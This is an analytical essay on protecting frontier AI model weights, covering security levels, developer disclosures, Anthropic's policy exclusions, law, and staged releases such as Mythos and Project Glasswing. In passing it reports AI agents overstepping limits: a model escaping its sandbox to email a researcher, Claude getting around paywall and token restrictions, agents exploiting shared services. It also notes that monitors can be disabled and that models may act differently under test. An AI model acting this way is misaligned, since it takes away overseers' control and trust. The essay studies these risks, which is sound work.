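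EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the level describes the companies, not their models. A company may protect some models much better than others. An unreleased model on a few isolated machines could be more secure than its developer's rating suggests, while a popular model that runs in many partners' data centres could be less secure.

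The leading companies seem to have improved, but slowly. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most of them at SL2 or SL3 in early 2024. That June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the consultancy Gladstone AI had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and found very poor protection against espionage at some of them. attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, later judged frontier companies to be broadly at SL3. If these estimates are right, the leaders have gained at most about one level in almost three years. This somewhat understates their work, because a level depends on which attackers a company can stop, and the attackers have improved too.

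### What the other developers disclose

Other developers reveal even less. The table compares Anthropic's statements with the safety frameworks of the other American companies as they stood in 2025, and with what the main Chinese developers have said.

| Developer | What it has published about protecting weights | Attackers it says it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A security standard, ten named controls and a list of exclusions | Criminals, activists and corporate spies |
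| OpenAI | The kinds of control that its most capable models need | Not specified |
| Google | The RAND level it recommends for each dangerous capability | Not specified |
| Meta | A plan to restrict access to high-risk models | Not specified |
| xAI | A general claim about its security | Motivated attackers without a state behind them |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Very little | Not specified |

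Google's framework is the most useful of these for judging the argument about transformative AI. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate a research team's work. SL4 is better protection than OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have today. But Google recommended the levels to the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on what other developers did.

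Meta said in its framework that it would stop developing any model that reached its highest risk category, limit access to a few experts and protect the model from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under that wording, Meta could forgo protections it considered too expensive. It has tightened its physical security, though. Constantin reports that its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This probably protects Meta's research ideas more than its model weights, which are on servers elsewhere.

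xAI's claim would put it at about SL3. That is hard to square with the two months it took to disable a published access key in 2025, although the key did not expose any weights.

Protecting weights matters less for several Chinese developers because they publish the weights of their best models. Moonshot had to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights secret for only a few weeks after releasing the model to customers. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to guard unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, but it hasn't published a detailed account of how it does so. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports to stop them from travelling freely, which suggests it was worried about leaks. If a Chinese company came close to transformative AI and stopped publishing its weights, outsiders would know almost nothing about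 how well it protected them.

### What Anthropic promises and what it excludes

Anthropic is the easiest company to criticise because it publishes the most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first released in September 2023, ties its safeguards to what its models can do. The company activated the policy's third tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon.

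Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that tier. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (highly skilled employees working for a state), but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" to a footnote in the published history of its policy. Greenblatt, who had proposed limits on outgoing data, pointed out at the time that the company had weakened its requirements about a week before announcing that it met them.

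The change is easier to defend than its timing. Very few organisations can reliably stop a trusted engineer from misusing access that the job requires, and a company that admits this is more honest than one that promises protection it can't deliver. Anthropic also kept trying to catch insiders. Plans it had published in October 2024 included simulated insider attacks, sweeps of its offices for listening devices and fake model weights as bait, and it now has staff who look for insider risks. But a developer is supposed to meet a standard before it builds or releases a more dangerous model. If it rewrites the standard just before a release, outsiders can't tell whether it found a mistake in the standard or just couldn't comply in time.

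*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* excludes state attacks that use new chains of zero-days from the scope of the company's protections, and says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could stop such attackers. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems, so it can't be certain about them. But a rival that had reached SL4 would have good commercial reasons to say so, and no developer claims SL4 in the frameworks in the table. Anthropic also expects defence to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies, and partly because AI helps attackers improve faster than defenders can.

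Critics also doubt that Anthropic meets its ASL-3 standard even for the attackers it is supposed to stop, which include corporate espionage teams. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these have to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Claude on their own machines. If so, Anthropic probably doesn't meet the standard.

Anthropic could reply that cloud technicians with access to those machines count as insiders, so the 2025 exclusion applies to them. The policy would then be accurate as worded, but it would leave out many thousands of people whom Anthropic neither employs nor vets. The company could also point to the protections it demands from its cloud providers, but the inspections and test results needed to judge them aren't public. Or it could say that "corporate espionage" normally means a competitor breaking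 in, not a supplier abusing its position. But Google is both a supplier and a competitor, so this defence is weak in its case.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about what the policy says. But the more plausible danger in practice is that a state recruits one of a cloud company's technicians, and Anthropic openly excludes that danger.

How firmly such promises bind developers also matters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) takes them "seriously" but no longer literally. He expects a developer to change its rules or find a way around them if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, but to act with care if a model is clearly dangerous without technically crossing one. He credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with good decisions so far about what to release. His view gives some reassurance about the companies' present leaders, but much less about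 what they would do in a close race, when they would have the strongest reasons to decide that a rule didn't apply.

Even a sincere self-assessment can miss things. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic admitted in August that its February report had not considered the platforms on which outside contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic had run these platforms for eleven months without the classifiers that block dangerous biology, and it raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low. A few contractors also exploited a flaw in one platform to get a key to models outside their work, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, cut off access within 90 minutes, and found no sign that anyone had reached the weights.

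### What security costs a developer

Rosen said that to improve their security, the two companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly, and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. All of these measures would slow their research. A simple model shows why a company might sensibly refuse to take them, even if doing so would make everyone better off.

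Suppose a security measure costs C, including the cost of delay, and lowers the chance of a theft by Δp. A theft would cost the developer D and everyone else E. The measure pays for the developer if

Δp × D > C

but it is worthwhile for society as a whole if

Δp × (D + E) > C

A developer can lose money on security that is worth far more than it costs, because much of the benefit goes to others. As an invented example, suppose a theft would cost the developer $50 billion and others $450 billion. A $3 billion programme that lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points would save the developer $1 billion on average, and everyone together $10 billion. The developer would lose $2 billion on a programme worth more than three times its cost. Nobody knows the real figures, but the harm to others from the theft of a transformative system could be far more than nine times the developer's own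 loss.

Delay is often the biggest part of C. If a company leads its nearest rival by two months, a control that sets its research back by two weeks shortens that lead by a quarter. If both companies had to adopt the control and it delayed them equally, the lead would stay at two months. In August, Anthropic made a similar point about slowing AI development, saying the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate their pace.

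This model can make companies look more reluctant than they are. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using more autonomous agents than existing monitoring could handle. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

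The teams reduced how many people and programs have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. They set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to authenticate to each other, and retired some shared services broadly like those OpenAI's agents later exploited. These are substantial improvements, and the company gave up some product development to make them.

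But the effort lasted only a few months, and the improvements mostly use existing technology of the sort RAND had recommended two years earlier. They don't show that a company would accept the permanent slowdown from isolated networks and strict compartments. Anthropic also acted when it saw that its own model had become a target, which is when self-interest should most strongly motivate a company to improve security. The *Financial Times* reported Anthropic's low rating several months after most teams had finished. RAND may have made the assessments earlier or missed some of the changes, but Anthropic's August report, written after the effort, still excluded states and sophisticated insiders.

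Developers have also hired people who know how spies work. Constantin writes that in August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. The company has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated visitor meeting rooms from private ones. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff for risks, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

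Former officers can teach employees to recognise an approach from a foreign agency and design better checks on new staff, but they no longer have the powers of their old jobs. A company can't intercept a foreign agency's messages or place a source inside it, so it may learn of a plan to recruit one of its engineers only if the engineer reports it or the government passes on a warning.

### What the law requires

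Lawmakers have begun to regulate weight security, but mostly by making companies write their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

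SB 53 does not specify how good the security must be or which attackers it must stop, so a company that openly promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot. Companies may also black out details that would help attackers, which is sensible but makes the frameworks harder to judge. Anthropic has a separate document for this law, so a breach of the RSP would not automatically be illegal.

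California's reporting rule has a large gap. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency copied a model and quietly used it for research, the theft would cause neither, at least at first, so the rule wouldn't require the developer to report it to the state. The developer might still have to inform investors or federal agencies.

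New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers. It requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a theft of weights was reportable if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is very little for a company that spends billions of dollars on a data centre.

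European law imposes a more direct duty and much larger penalties. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A code of practice from July 2025 spells this out. A company that signs it has to name the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's measures include encrypting weights, hardening the software that can reach them, checking the backgrounds of people with access, and having outside parties test the defences. Signatories must report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days.

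An earlier draft of the code had made RAND's SL3 the minimum, but the final text lets each company set its own goal based on what its models can do. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since stealing it would give a thief little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

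No law on this list requires SL4, and none clearly requires SL3. These laws could still help, because outsiders can notice when a company weakens a published goal, and security staff can cite the risk of a fine when colleagues want to move faster. Anthropic (2026) itself proposed legal obligations for frontier developers in June, though it said it was more confident about some parts of the proposal than others.

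### The case for state help or control

Governments can do several things that companies can't. Rosen wants the United States to give AI companies classified assessments of the threats they face and access to government security specialists. A company may now be spending heavily to block one route of attack while an intelligence agency knows that foreign hackers prefer another. A government can also investigate foreign agents, use records that companies aren't allowed to see to vet employees, and require every developer to meet the same standard, as Neuberger suggested.

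*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* favours a partnership in which companies contribute their knowledge of AI and the government contributes expertise and money. Aschenbrenner went much further in *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies working for it much as defence contractors do, and he thought nothing less would keep the weights from China.

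State control would not guarantee security. The NSA and the CIA both lost control of some of their hacking tools, and in 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people. A single national project would also be a more valuable target than any one company. Partly for this reason, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that it was unclear whether merging Western AGI projects would improve security.

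Secrecy is also dangerous, because it can keep developers and independent researchers from learning about failures. Much of what outsiders know about AI agents breaking out of test environments comes from reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI chose to publish. Anthropic looked for its own cases only because OpenAI had disclosed one. If both companies had been working on classified projects, Anthropic might never have looked. A government could share such lessons among people with clearances, but that would leave out most independent researchers, who have often found problems that developers missed.

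The most serious objection to good weight security is that it could make it easier for a few people to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The danger is greatest if a handful of people control the best models and nobody else can see how they use them. Good weight security makes that situation harder to avoid because it deliberately limits how many people can access the model or know what it is doing.

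Private control is not clearly safer, since a company's leaders could abuse such a model too, and voters can't remove them. But a government and the companies it regulates can check each other to some extent, and merging them would remove that check. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic and the US defence department quarrelled publicly over the company's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses of Claude. That dispute could not have happened if the department had owned the model. Whether that would have been good or bad depends on how much one trusts the department.

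A state project might also alarm other countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would notice a huge American effort to build superintelligent AI and might sabotage it before it succeeded. Better protection against theft would not reassure those rivals, and might make sabotage more attractive, because they could no longer hope to catch up by stealing the result.

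Developers could get much of the benefit of state help without the state owning or running their models. American nuclear power stations are a useful precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that a private operator must be able to stop, and tests each site with a mock assault at least every three years. Its rules don't require operators to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because defending against one is the government's job. A similar rule for AI could require developers to prove that they meet SL3 or SL4, and make the government responsible for helping them against stronger attacks.

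The comparison with power stations is weakest for the theft of model weights, where the danger from states is greatest. Soldiers can defend a power station from outside its fence, but to stop a foreign agency from copying weights, a government would have to monitor the developer's networks and staff from within. That would give the government much of the access that people who fear concentrated power want to deny it. Using inspectors from several bodies, publishing summaries of their findings, and banning the use of security access to operate the model would reduce this risk, but the inspections and summaries would also give more people some knowledge of the defences.

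## Releasing a powerful model in stages

A developer that can't yet protect a model from states still has to decide who may use it. The usual approach is a staged release, in which the developer's own staff use the model first, then outside testers and selected partners, then customers in general. At each stage the developer learns more about the model and can still stop the release before many people are able to misuse it.

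It makes sense to widen access gradually because small groups rarely run into rare problems. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that n independent tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so testers who run n tasks and see no harm can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n. A thousand tasks without harm show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. A service that handles a million tasks a day could still cause harm up to 3,000 times a day at that rate. A million tasks without harm would lower that limit to three times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and some models behave differently when a task looks like a test.

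### From employees to everyone

| Stage | Who gains access | What can go wrong | What the developer should have first | Can it reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and the AI agents they run | Secret misuse, or agents that damage systems | Early tests of dangerous abilities, monitoring and secure weights | Yes, but the weights remain a target |
| Outside testers | Government institutes and research groups | Leaks, or accidents while safeguards are off | Secure accounts and sandboxes | Yes |
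| Vetted partners | Selected companies and institutions | Someone at a partner passes on access | Test results and checks on each partner | Mostly |
| Paying customers | Almost anyone | Large-scale misuse and distillation | Safeguards that survive serious attacks | Partly, since copied answers are gone for good |
| Published weights | Everyone | Misuse with no safeguards at all | Evidence that the model is safe enough without them | No |

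Anthropic now reviews a model before wide internal use. According to thezvi, this review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies mainly on tests of earlier versions. As an extra precaution, the company first used Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, only where controls were better.

After that, the company depends on monitoring. Older Claude models read records of what its agents do, and people check about 50 of the most worrying records a week. Anthropic concedes that the monitoring system misses some use and that there are simple ways to disable it. When staff asked recent models to guess the system's main weaknesses, the models did not name these. This is mildly reassuring, although a model that planned to exploit the weaknesses would also have kept quiet about them.

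Most known accidents so far have been small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the harm was minimal, but an agent that gets around a paywall might also get around a more important restriction.

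Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed or would rather not see. Anthropic lists AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. Testers often need a model with some of its safeguards off, which is how AISI's agents came to attack real people's software. Testers may also get very little information. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models.

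Better access doesn't fix tests that have become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning models score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. The developer then has to rely on experts' judgement, which is easier to bias when a launch date is near.

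With an ordinary model, partners get access only days before everyone else. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes selected customers trying a new model on their own work to find out where it fails. But for a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, the partner stage may have to last months, and each additional partner adds to the risk of a leak. If 50 partners each had an independent 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

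Once a model is on general sale, the developer has to watch for misuse among customers who may not want it to see their data. Many businesses insist on zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't keep their prompts and answers. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that attackers sometimes use a customer's stolen credentials, which is hard to notice without monitoring traffic. Anthropic plans to store the data in cloud systems that the customer controls and still check it for misuse. Until this is ready, it is letting eligible customers use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, so it has less data to search if someone hijacks one of their accounts.

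A developer can withdraw a model from sale, though this causes some disruption for customers who have built products on it. Withdrawing a model doesn't delete its weights. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back. It therefore has to guard a growing archive of weights.

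Publishing the weights is the only step that can't be undone. Before publishing them, a developer should have skilled people try to remove the safeguards and restore any abilities the developer has weakened, because others will try to do the same. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers for a few weeks before publishing it, which gave outsiders some time to test the model but little time to act on what they found.

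### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The best-known staged release so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Its main reason was the model's skill at hacking. In one experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw that people had missed in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers might have used it to find flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

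Anthropic's risk reports don't treat hacking as a core threat, which thezvi finds odd, so the company made this decision outside its usual thresholds. The model's own behaviour was another concern. In one test, it escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from such behaviour as very low, but higher than for earlier models. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should worry more about losing control of a model like this than about criminals misusing it. Limiting access to a short list of customers protects much less against loss of control than against misuse, since the model can misbehave for a trusted customer too.

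Anthropic instead offered the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. It chose partners mainly for how many other people depend on their software or services. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. This was a sensible way to choose, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects hundreds of millions of people who will never use Mythos. But it favoured large American companies, and most hospitals, smaller businesses and foreign governments had to wait for others to fix the software they use.

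The programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a single month, according to The Next Web. But a flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the update, so the number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of success than the number found. When Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and each report takes them time to check.

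### The same weights as Mythos 5, with more classifiers

In June, Anthropic found a way to sell a model of this class more widely. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) describes one model that Anthropic launched in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only a small group vetted by the company could use Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same weights, but Fable 5 has stronger classifiers, which block dangerous hacking and biology. A vetted customer who needs help with such work can apply for Mythos 5.

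This arrangement lets a developer offer most of a model's abilities to millions of people without training a second model. The developer can also tighten or loosen the classifiers without changing the weights. The classifiers seem to have worked fairly well so far. Anthropic's September report on misuse included only one case that involved Fable or Mythos, which was illicit distillation. But the company can report only the misuse it noticed, and most hackers may have preferred models that refused less.

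The arrangement also makes the classifiers a single point of failure, because anyone who gets past them has something close to Mythos 5. According to thezvi, AISI is much better at finding new ways around Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other sources, so an unusually good attacker might find some that the company has missed. Strict classifiers can also block legitimate work, because biologists and security researchers use many of the same words and methods as attackers, and thezvi calls the biological restrictions "draconian".

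A safeguard that was adequate for Fable 5 in June may not be adequate for its successors. By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because, as Johnson reports, it had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. A staged release is supposed to allow for such delays when the evidence isn't good enough.

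### How rivals shortened the head start

Withholding Mythos helped defenders only while attackers had nothing similar, and rival companies soon had similar models. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI offered vetted security professionals a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for their work. Before the end of April, AISI found that its successor, GPT-5.5, did about as well as Mythos Preview on hacking tests. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public, though with safeguards.

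A model without enforceable safeguards arrived later, on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This was 211 days after Glasswing started, and AISI found that the model matched the later Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Glasswing therefore gave defenders a head start of between three weeks and seven months, depending mostly on how well OpenAI's safeguards held. The head start may have lasted longer for some attacks, because Moonshot had weakened its model's ability to write exploits.

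A lot of software can be fixed in seven months, but not in three weeks. One developer's restraint helps much more if its rivals are restrained too. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's cyberattack capabilities. But companies that hold a model back still have reasons to publicize its abilities, and doing so spurs competitors on. As thezvi points out, showing what is possible and profitable attracts investment.

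### Access failures at Anthropic's vendors

Vetting customers carefully doesn't help if other people can reach the model by another route. Contractors at data-labelling vendors rate Claude's answers, and from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran the platforms they use without biological classifiers. Over those eleven months, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models.

The Next Web attributes the problem to a setting intended only for internal use. The setting stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have flagged, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have noticed the problem. Anthropic had left vendors to screen the contractors, and many vendors had no process that could have stopped someone who wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job testing the model's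 safeguards.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed on the platforms in that time and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to try to get dangerous answers.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations contained information with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public, partly because most conversations were short.

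This is decent evidence that large numbers of contractors weren't designing weapons, but weaker evidence that no single careful contractor was. The review relied on Sonnet 5 to pick out the dangerous conversations, and Sonnet 5 could have missed some. A bigger weakness is that staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged conversations (8%) from the safeguard tests, which Anthropic itself reasoned were the best place for an attacker to get hired. If five of the 378 had been real attempts to build a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people perhaps a week.

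In the second failure, a few contractors got an API key through a flaw in one of the platforms. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. This is probably the same incident that *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported in April, days after the model's limited release. Anthropic said then that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor.

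Anthropic checked the logs and thinks the contractors did little harm. Distillation would have worried thezvi most, since answers from a restricted model are valuable to anyone training a rival model. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners one by one, while people it had not vetted could get access another way. The company wrote that the classifier gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

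### Danger before release

A developer could decide that all this is too risky and keep its best model to itself. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explained that a powerful model can harm the public even while it is still inside the company, because someone might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended. At the time, most developers' safety policies focused on testing a model before its release, an approach that works for products like cars, which mainly endanger their users.

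METR also pointed out that a company can end the risks from public or internal use of a model by stopping that use. Training is harder to undo, because once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if nobody is using the model. A developer should therefore secure its systems before it trains the model, and its most important security decision comes before it discusses a release. METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, forecasting those abilities before training, and telling the public more about unreleased models.

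Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally, and had not run all its usual pre-release tests on the model. According to thezvi, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of a set of difficult problems from Anthropic's past research, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% might be able to replace its research staff. A rival would therefore find Model 2 very useful, and Anthropic doesn't claim it can protect the model from a state.

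Outsiders also see less of such a model. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of determining that an internal model goes significantly beyond its last risk report. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company missed this deadline for Mythos. Even if Anthropic met the deadline, the rule is weak, because the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, and outsiders can't tell when it does. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold it to its mission, can demand an outside review of its risk reports but had not done so by August.

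For that month's report, Anthropic did ask a copy of Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal documents and messages. The copy objected that the company had blacked out an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the incident blacked out.

Employees of AI companies know the most about unreleased models, and some of them are worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think AI is becoming powerful faster than people are learning to control it. The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article doesn't show what most employees think. It does suggest that the companies' best unreleased models are much more capable than the public ones.

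Releasing the model would bring in more testers and give defenders time to prepare, but it would also expose the model to misuse and distillation. If the developer waits, a less careful rival may overtake it, which is Karnofsky's deployment problem. Secrecy offers some protection against theft, as METR acknowledged, but a company with thousands of employees, some of whom talk to journalists, would find it hard to rely on.

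Holding back a model's release reduces misuse by customers but hardly affects the risk of theft, which depends mainly on how well the developer protects the weights. A developer that expects to be unable to protect a model would therefore do better to delay training it than to delay releasing it.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic announced a delay of this kind on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It wants to use the time to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they do what people intend. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer. More than 100 technical staff, including several leaders of its capabilities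 research, are moving to safety and security work in the meantime.

The company also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. This gives staff time to look for problems before the model can pass them on to its successor, for instance by writing flawed training code. Employees can still use the model for other work, and the wait does nothing to prevent theft.

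A two-week wait may be too short. OpenAI took 23 days to contain its agents after an alarm about them, and Anthropic's faulty classifier setting went unnoticed for eleven months. A wait also helps only if people use it to run tests whose results could extend it. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) compares them with the 60 to 90 days that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed as a legal limit for the whole industry.

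Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* explains why he still wants Anthropic to stay among the leaders. He thinks competitors copy a successful company's good practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

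Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, doubts that this is a good trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic sets off both a race toward better safety practices and a race toward superintelligence, and that even its own practices are far from good enough. He adds that a company could still set a good example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. The delay will test Amodei's theory. It will gain some support if other developers also postpone training until their security improves, but if they use the six weeks to catch up, that will be some evidence for Mowshowitz's view.

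### Government access before release

In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order does not require developers to get a licence to release a model. Government testers can use classified knowledge of how states attack, and they don't lose money if a launch is delayed.

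Events that month made the system look less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, almost certainly the newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

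The withdrawal shows that a government can reverse a release quickly while the developer still controls the weights. A government could not have done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But without published criteria, a developer can't tell which test results would lead to a withdrawal, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted because of a danger, a mistake or a grudge. The lack of published reasons is worse in this case because Anthropic had quarrelled publicly with the defence department only months earlier.

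Two days before the withdrawal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei thought the executive order should go further. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, automated AI research and loss of control. Critics of such proposals suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. That is a reason to examine who would have to comply, but the tests might be worthwhile even if Anthropic benefited from them.

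Amodei's November proposals would also cover models that are not for sale. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when to pause training. The June order, by contrast, counts the government's 30 days back from a public release, so they would never begin for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release.
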